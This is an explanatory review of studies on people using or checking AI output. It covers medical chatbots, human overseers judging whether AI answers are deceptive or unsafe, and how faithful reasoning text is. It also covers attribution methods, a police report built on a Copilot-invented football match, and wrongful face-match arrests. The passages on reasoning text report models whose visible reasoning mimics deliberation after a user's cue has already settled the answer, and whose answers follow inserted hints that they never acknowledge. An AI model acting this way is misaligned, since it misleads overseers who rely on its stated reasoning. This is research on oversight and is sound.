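Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost when people use chatbots to judge medical scenarios. They gave 1,298 British adults scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors and asked them to respond as if they were the patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source they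 normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
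| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The controls' odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that up to about 48% of controls named one. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. So the chatbot users did no better than the controls on either task, although the models alone were far better than either group at naming conditions.

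About a quarter of the right answers never appeared in the model's replies. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar terms, the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

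Many users also saw the right condition among the chatbot's suggestions but couldn't tell it from the others. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. If they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions, about 34% would have been relevant, so their own judgment added little.

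The table probably overstates the gap between models and users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that names several possibilities has more chances to score than a person who names one. This can't explain why users did worse than the controls. The scores for the course of action don't have this problem, because there was only one right choice.

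A doctor would normally find the missing information by asking for it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical AI skip this stage by presenting cases that somebody has already put into words. It cites a classic study by Hampton and others, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted for 66 of 80 new outpatients. Having another model play the patient doesn't reproduce the problem well either. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real users, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios real users would find hard.

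Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Models have improved a great deal since, but newer ones still make mistakes in tests when they work alone. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three models tested sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation by Ramaswamy and others in which ChatGPT Health directed more than half of emergencies to care within 24 to 48 hours instead of an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends had played down the symptoms.

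How researchers phrase the question affects such results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compares exam-style questions, which forced newer models to choose one of four letters, with messages written the way patients write. The messages make the test more realistic, but no patients took part. A newer model might ask better questions and learn the symptoms that users had left out, or its users might leave out just as much. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the 2024 experiment with current models and real people.

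People with some training can do much better with a chatbot than Bean's participants did. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, of a disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The LLM greatly improved the students' accuracy, but this result doesn't show whether they did better than the LLM would have done alone.

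Training isn't always enough. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a pilot trial in which teams of students treated simulated injuries. Access to an LLM made them neither faster nor more accurate. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the LLM chose a wrong answer. Observers noticed badly worded questions and teams that stopped talking to one another while they read the screen. A student with a written case can take time to describe it fully, which is harder during an emergency.

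Radiologists lose an AI's right answers even though it can examine the X-ray directly, without anyone describing it. A study by Agarwal, Moehring and others is one of the clearest examples. According to Bean and colleagues, its radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone either way. The radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight, and if the AI is more accurate, a radiologist who moves only a little towards its answer will often still make the wrong decision. In another experiment Bean and colleagues cite, doctors with an LLM diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the LLM alone.

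### When the person's job is to catch the AI's errors

Some people use AI to help them answer a question, while others check an AI's output, for example by judging whether its plan is dangerous or whether it is lying. A checker can improve on the AI's accuracy only by correcting its wrong answers, since agreeing with its right answers leaves accuracy unchanged.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 such questions. Some were about facts or cultural knowledge, and others were about deception, unsafe actions or bias. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The human answer was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time.

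People and Sonnet had similar scores but made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions. An ideal combination, which picked the right answer whenever either had it, would add that 12.7% to Sonnet's 65.3% and be right on 78.0% of the questions.

Shi and colleagues then tested whether AI help made people better at checking. In one version, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short reason. The next table shows the results. Some entries are calculated from the reported percentages.

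| Share of all questions | People without help | People shown possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both people and Sonnet right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Only people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |
| *People's overall accuracy* | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| *Ideal combination* | 78.0% | 72.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people with help were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people without help. People with help did better on the questions that Sonnet got right, but a checker's agreement is of little use there. As a result, the ideal combination was nearly six points worse.

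The other kind of help split each question into smaller ones. Gemini, Google's model, answered the ones where its confidence was high and left the rest to the person. This raised people's overall accuracy to 64.5%, about one percentage point above Gemini's own, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have concluded that its checkers had improved.

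In the first version, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the screen was right, people chose the right one only 11% of the time in a test about lying and 16% of the time in a test about which reply a user would prefer. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. Sonnet may have given more persuasive reasons for the wrong answer, or the questions may have been the kind that mislead both people and models.

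These comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences in accuracy. Within each set of questions, different people took part in each condition, and the available records don't show that the researchers assigned them at random. The models that suggested answers also couldn't search the web, while the models used for comparison could on two sets of questions. On one of these sets, which had factual questions, people who saw suggested answers were 26.3 points less accurate than people without help. Poor suggestions could explain part of that gap, even if people read them as carefully as anyone could expect.

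Shi and colleagues also chose questions that were hard for AI, and rejected many existing tests because models already scored too well on them. The 12.7% is therefore not a general estimate of how much people can add. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a perfect checker can raise its accuracy by at most five percentage points.

A computer could instead decide whose answer to use, for instance by taking the human answer when the model is unsure. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. People and models made different mistakes, but their confidence didn't show reliably enough which of them was wrong.

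Even with more time and access to other sources, people aren't necessarily more accurate than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, or around 16 hours per person. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 74%, or 73% if they also had a GPT-4-written list of points to check.

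The participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues connect this with *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who expects an answer to be right may look for support and stop once they find it. That is plausible, but the questions were difficult, and a neutral researcher might have found the same misleading pages. Separating the two explanations would require a large group that researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answer. The study had such a group, but it included only ten people.

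Another of their experiments more directly supports the idea that people give too little attention to the other side. The researchers had 192 people each answer four questions with the help of a chatbot. People were right 55% of the time by themselves and 71% after the chat, while the model was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and their advantage over all questions was not significant.

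Evidence that comes with an answer can also make an error harder to catch. Before making their final choice, the physicians in the skin-disease experiment judged whether each passage that CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and a physician had first chosen the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases after judging that no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 after judging that at least one did. The numbers are small, and the direction of cause is uncertain because physicians already inclined to believe CORA may have judged its passages more favorably.

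The physicians still had good reason to give weight to the citations. In cases where only one of the two was right, CORA or the physician's first answer, CORA was right in 121 and the physician in 23 when a passage seemed to support CORA. When no passage did, CORA was right in 50 and the physician in 25. Physicians who found no support rarely changed their answers, so they avoided nearly all of CORA's errors in that group but rejected 33 of its right answers. By the break-even calculation for overruling an AI, they were too suspicious of answers without apparent support, even though they look like the more careful readers.

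Synergy does sometimes occur. In an early experiment, published in 2022, Bowman and others found that people who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the success on those questions could have come from a simpler strategy of answering by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works as long as people know things that the model gets wrong, and it doesn't require them to spot bad answers on unfamiliar subjects. It will help on fewer questions as models learn more.

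## Do explanations and reasoning text show why the machine answered as it did?

Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application and gives a short credit history as the main reason. The applicant wants to know whether that was really the reason, while the loan officer wants to know whether to overrule the software. An explanation might help only one of them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the model's actual computation, and judges its *utility* by whether it helps people achieve their goals. A third quality, *plausibility*, is whether the explanation makes sense to people.

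People can mistake a plausible explanation for one that shows how a model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people a model's answers to exam problems. Some participants also saw the reasoning text that the model had written before answering, and others saw a justification written afterwards by a second model that had played no part in producing the answers. In 83% of cases, participants found the justification helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text.

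### Deleting one sentence

A model writes its reasoning text before its answer, so the text can affect the answer, but perhaps not in the way a reader would expect. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences a later one depends on. They took a sentence from a reasoning text, deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. In symbols, sentence t depends on an earlier sentence c if

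M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Here q is the original question, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The model always chose its most probable next word, so a change could not be due to chance. A second language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings of 2 or below counted as a change, ratings of 8 or above counted as no change, and the cases in between were left out. The method can't test the sentence immediately before the target, because if that sentence is removed, the model will write it again.

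One of their examples asks how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Partway through, the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences this depended on. One said that James was doing sprints, another restated the problem, including the 60 metres, and the other two were "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and "First, let's understand the components here." The right answer is the "Hmm" sentence. When the researchers deleted it, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Without the restatement, which looks like the obvious choice, the model still writes that each sprint is 60 metres.

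Levy and colleagues made 50 such questions from 30 reasoning texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for 15 school arithmetic problems. Eighty people with university degrees answered all 50 questions, and high scorers received bonuses. Each question also showed how the target sentence would begin if the crucial sentence were missing. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did people with a scientific background or experience of reasoning text. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time (42% in the paper's abstract).

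Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9% on Qwen-3's, where they would have done better by guessing. There were only about 25 questions for each model, so a few odd ones could account for much of this gap. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the 29% average as a general measure of how well people read reasoning text.

The test also uses a strict definition of dependence. If a fact appears in two places, deleting either copy may change nothing, even if the model uses both. James's 60 metres were also in the original question, which the model could still see, and this is probably why deleting the restatement had no effect. Deleting "Hmm" changed what the model wrote next, but nothing in the example suggests it would have changed the final answer of 540 metres. Someone could correctly think that the model multiplied three numbers and still get the test question wrong.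 The result is therefore good evidence that people can't trace how one sentence leads to the next, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the method behind an answer.

### Steps that change the answer

A 2026 study looked at the final answer instead. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen models finish the same solution 50 times from each point in the reasoning text, and counted how often they reached the original answer. The importance of a step a, given everything before it (s), is the change it makes to that probability:

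A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This did not change the probability of a correct answer. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a wrong sign. The two sentences look much alike, so a reader would have had little reason to treat them differently.

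Du and colleagues tested whether language models could find the steps that mattered. In the main test, fewer than one step in 50 changed the probability by more than ten points, and even the best ordinary model was poor at finding such steps. Models that the researchers trained for the task did better, but mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In wrong solutions, 55 to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% mattered, close to the most that measurement noise allowed. In right solutions, only 8 to 16% did, though about 72% was possible. The trained models may have done better on wrong solutions partly because the small models that wrote them often settled on a wrong answer only as they stated it, so a judge could score well by flagging the last step.

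A step can score low on this measure even if the model couldn't have skipped it. If a model always gets the same intermediate result right, writing it down doesn't change the probability of the final answer, even though the answer depends on it. So the measure identifies the steps that change the probability of the final answer, but people may read a solution for other reasons.

The researchers also gave a model 100 stories in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong, then added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model agreed with the cue's view 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it. The share of reasoning texts with at least one step that mattered to the answer fell from 58% to 15% when the cue was added. In most cases the cue had apparently settled the answer before the reasoning began, yet the text would still have looked to a reader like someone weighing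 the arguments. The model was very small, so the figures may not apply to larger ones, but users often give a chatbot the same kind of cue when they mention what they think.

Reasoning text can still affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted hints into the reasoning text of three open models. It found that reasoning text shapes the models' answers but that the models don't acknowledge this. Du and colleagues also cite work suggesting that reasoning text is more faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. Their own results fit this, because nearly all solutions to the hardest competition problems had at least one step that mattered, while fewer solutions to easy problems did. Levy and colleagues used easy arithmetic, which their models always got right, so they may have tested people on the least informative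 kind of reasoning text.

Clearer presentation can help people understand reasoning text, but they may still not know which sentences the model used to reach its answer. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), readers looked at different parts of the same reasoning text, and many found it too long and repetitive to follow. *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) found that people understood reasoning text more accurately, and with less effort, from a visual layout than from the raw text.

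### Marking the inputs that mattered

Reasoning text is specific to language models. For other models, such as those that score loan applicants, a common explanation is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. LIME calculates these numbers by making many slightly altered copies of the case, recording the model's prediction for each, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP adds an input to different combinations of the others and averages the change in the prediction. Gradient methods measure how much a very slight change in each input would change the prediction.

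Explanation methods can disagree even about a very simple model. Suppose a risk score is the number of earlier crimes plus three times the number of weeks spent in jail, and a defendant has ten earlier crimes and one week in jail. A gradient method ranks jail time as more important, because another week would add three points and another crime only one. A method that divides up the actual score ranks earlier crimes as more important, because they account for 10 of the 13 points. Both rankings are correct, because the first method measures how much the score would change if an input changed, while the second measures how much each input contributed to the score.

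Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often attribution methods disagree. They compared six methods on four datasets, covering criminal defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. One measure was the share of the most important inputs that two methods had in common, and a stricter one counted only those that both methods ranked in the same position. On news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels showed almost no agreement.

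Of 25 data scientists interviewed for one study, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a method treat a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan while another treated it as a reason not to. That data scientist would have trusted the model's prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method was better in principle or more recent (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME or SHAP was the usual choice for data in tables (23%). The paper also reports that 86% of practitioners used arbitrary rules or didn't know how to resolve disagreements, but that figure comes from only 14 people.

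Choosing between explanations by intuition defeats one of their main purposes, which is to show whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as race. An auditor who picks whichever explanation looks most sensible is most likely to reject the one that reveals the problem.

Later work has explained much of the disagreement without removing it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), many of the methods calculate different quantities, as in the risk-score example, so there was no reason to expect them to agree. The paper also cites a proof that no method can have all of a short list of desirable properties. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement mainly to inputs that affect the prediction jointly and inputs that tend to vary together. If income and house price rise together, for example, methods differ in how they divide the credit between the two.

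Some of the variation is noise. SHAP and LIME usually rely on random samples, so running either one twice on the same case gives different numbers, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out. Attributions also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models of different types that made the same predictions and got different attributions. Each explanation may be true of its own model, but two lenders could refuse the same applicant and give different reasons, which would reflect the lender's choice of software as much as the applicant's finances.

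*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a credit-risk model using two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. Their lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common, but LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because the result would not describe either one.

*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between explanation methods as stronger evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, and disagreement as a sign of where to look harder. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) objects that agreement between two methods can't establish that either is faithful. Both are right, because agreement makes a quirk of one method less likely but doesn't rule out an error that both share. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that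 explanation methods agree about them, but agreement produced this way is no longer an independent check.

### Do explanations help people decide?

A reader who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need a faithful explanation. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge their work on explaining models by the decisions it makes possible. By that standard, an explanation is useful to someone checking an answer if it makes them more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones.

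Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran an early large test of this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose the cases so that the AI was about as accurate as people. All participants with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had written.

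On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either alone, at 89%. When they also saw highlighted phrases explaining the answer, they were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks, even when a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand. Explanations for the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. Since the AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, a one-point gain on those was enough to cancel a five-point loss on the other eight.

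Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations were about five points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Participants may have learned to ignore the AI on these reviews, because most of its mistakes were obvious and they found out after each review whether they had been right.

Palod and colleagues ran a similar test with language models. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, four right and four wrong.

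| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the table, people who saw reasoning text accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so their judgments improved as much as those of people who saw arguments for and against. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The results for the one-sided argument fit that claim better, but its effect on wrong answers was small. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of around seven points could easily be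 chance, including the apparent benefit of arguments for and against on wrong answers.

### Evidence instead of explanations

A reader can also check an answer by looking at the evidence, without knowing how the model reached it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents the AI had used, and then chose either to use its verdict or to do more research.

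The researchers randomly assigned people to see an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or only the verdict and percentage.

| Explanation | Used the AI when it was right | Used the AI when it was wrong | Share of people who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

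Across the three groups, people used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, with no statistically significant differences between groups. People reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. Those who had an explanation were less likely to open every document, but they did no worse. The explanations quoted the documents, which may have saved people some reading.

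The study can't show whether the documents protected people from wrong verdicts, because all three groups had them. Participants also saw how certain the AI was, and they used its verdict more often when its certainty was high. Choosing "do more research" was easy because somebody else would have to do it. The people who trusted the AI least used the documents most, but their distrust may have been either a cause or a result of their checking.

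An experiment by Kim and others (2025), which both Palod and Warren and their colleagues describe, provides better evidence on this. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. However, participants opened a source only 22 to 28% of the time, and the researchers had picked accurate sources, whereas real citations are less dependable. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. Similarly, passages that seemed to back CORA made its errors harder for physicians to catch. In Warren's study, the documents were on the same screen as the verdict, which probably explains why so many people read them.

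### Why pooled studies look more favourable

Reviews that combine many experiments find that people who get AI advice with explanations do better on average than people without AI help. This seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, but much of the conflict comes from what each study compares. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but that explanations added little to the advice alone, so most of the benefit came from the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias also reported larger gains. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues compared people using generative AI with people working without it, so the average gain they found can't be used to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the answer it came with.

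The AI's accuracy also affects whether an explanation appears to help, just as it affects when people should overrule the AI. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept whichever one the AI gives. If the AI is right 87% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 7.4 points (8.7 − 1.3), although they have become no better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't rise at all. Many early studies used an AI like the first one. Bansal and colleagues list one on fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI about 75%. An explanation that merely persuades people to accept the AI's answers will look helpful in such a study, even though people would have done better by always copying the AI.

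Feedback may explain some of the remaining differences. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 experiments and found better results when people learned after each case whether they had been right, especially if they also had explanations. Feedback could teach people which explanations tend to come with wrong answers. But it can't account for all the differences, since the participants in Bansal's experiment had feedback after every case and explanations still added nothing overall.

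To settle the question, researchers would have to show everyone the same AI advice and confidence figures, then randomly assign each person to also see an explanation, the underlying evidence, both or neither. They would also have to vary the AI's accuracy and report results separately for its right and wrong answers, since people's average accuracy could rise through better judgment or just through agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right.

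## What happened when police, courts and companies acted on misread output?

Participants in these experiments risked little more than a bonus payment when they accepted a wrong answer, but outside the laboratory, people have gone to jail because someone else accepted one. Real cases also tend to involve more readers than an experiment does. A police report or a court filing may pass through several people, each of whom can assume that someone earlier has checked it. For each case, we ask what the system put out, what the reader took it to mean, which check was available and what followed.

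### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police were planning for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club whose previous visit to Amsterdam had ended in serious disorder. The force advised the city council's safety advisory group, which on 16 October told Villa not to give the visiting fans any tickets. After an outcry, the group arranged to reconsider the decision on 24 October, and its chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing.

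The police report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, traces the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Someone at the force told the inspectors about the search and called the claim "an AI hallucination".

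The force seems to have taken Copilot's sentence for an ordinary search result. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the inspectors and a committee of MPs that nobody had used AI to prepare the report. Steerpike, the *Spectator*'s political diarist, quotes his earlier explanation, "one individual doing one Google search", and his later letter apologising and admitting that the match came from Copilot. Guildford wrote that he had honestly believed the first account. If so, more than two months after the report the head of the force still didn't know what kind of output his officers had read. The difference matters because an AI assistant may have composed its sentence on the spot, rather than found it on a web page that somebody published.

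Checking either club's past fixtures would have exposed the error. The force had an intelligence unit to validate such material, but Cooke found that some of the report had never gone through it, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in writing the report.

On 16 October, the group advised banning the fans after a spoken briefing that, according to Cooke, contained none of the errors he lists. The written account of the invented match came eight days later, when the group was reconsidering, so it could not have influenced the original advice. But Cooke also says the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided to recommend a ban. His letter doesn't date the Copilot search, so the invented match may or may not have been one of those inaccuracies.

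It was also only one of eight inaccuracies that he lists in the report, and the only one he connects with AI. The others came from people misreading or exaggerating what they had heard and read about Amsterdam:

| What the police report stated | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
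| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One person went into a canal, a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports contain a single report of an assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

These errors all make the disorder look worse than it was, which supports Cooke's finding that confirmation bias affected both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly it pressed them. The reference to the invented match, as Cooke quotes it, doesn't describe anyone's behaviour, so it probably misled the group less than the claim about the river, which presented a victim as a culprit. A perfectly accurate AI assistant would have prevented only one of the eight errors.

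The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, described the bias more harshly than the inspector had. According to Westminster Brief's record of her Commons statement, she told MPs that the force sought only evidence for the ban it wanted. For example, she pointed out that officers spoke to the Dutch police but not to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully. Cooke agreed that the force consulted too narrowly, but he wrote that its first plans showed a genuine wish to accommodate the fans, that it changed its mind after meeting the Dutch police, and that he found no evidence of antisemitism or malign intent. Nobody can establish exactly what the Dutch police said at that meeting, because nobody recorded it and the officer who took notes threw them away after turning them into an email.

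Maccabi's fans stayed banned, and Guildford retired in January 2026, within days of Cooke's letter.

### Face matches and arrests

A matcher can work exactly as intended and still return mostly wrong people, as the calculation for a database of a million photographs showed. American police departments often have rules that treat a match as a lead to investigate, not an identification. Lawsuits over wrongful arrests are largely about whether officers investigated the match.

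A face search linked Alain Vizcay Osorio to a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank, and Osorio went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank at the time. In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, he sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the complaint describes a policy in Kilmer's department that a match alone can't establish identity.

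In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, for now, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits for damages unless they broke clearly established law.

When a defendant asks a court to throw out a complaint, the judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in it are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Meredith therefore decided only what would follow if Kilmer relied on the match alone, not whether he did. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and evidence may emerge that he had other grounds. Other federal trial judges don't have to follow the decision, although they may find it persuasive.

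An arrest warrant also needs the approval of a judicial officer, who normally sees only what the police put in the application. If the application says only "we have identified the suspect", the officer can't discount a face match it doesn't mention. Meredith wrote that there was "good reason" to believe no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name.

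Police in Florida face the same complaint. In August 2024 they arrested Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, over 300 miles from his home. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him, says in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* that an employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photographs through a face-recognition system, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph out of a line-up, and the police obtained a warrant.

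Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gives the facial recognition system's score as 93% similarity. A similarity score isn't a probability, but this one is easy to mistake for a 93% chance that Dillon was the man police were looking for.

The match and the line-up identification could both be wrong for the same reason. The resemblance that causes a false match can also mislead a witness, as it did in the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, so the line-up was weaker corroboration than it appeared.

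Police had better checks available, if the complaint is accurate. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers allege that the officer who applied for the warrant left out several facts he knew. A search of licence-plate records had indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, which is hard to reconcile with Dillon living in Fort Myers. Dillon denied being there, and he had distinctive features that the suspect lacked. The plate search doesn't prove much, since he could have travelled in someone else's car. But unlike the line-up, it didn't depend on his face, so it could have revealed the mistake.

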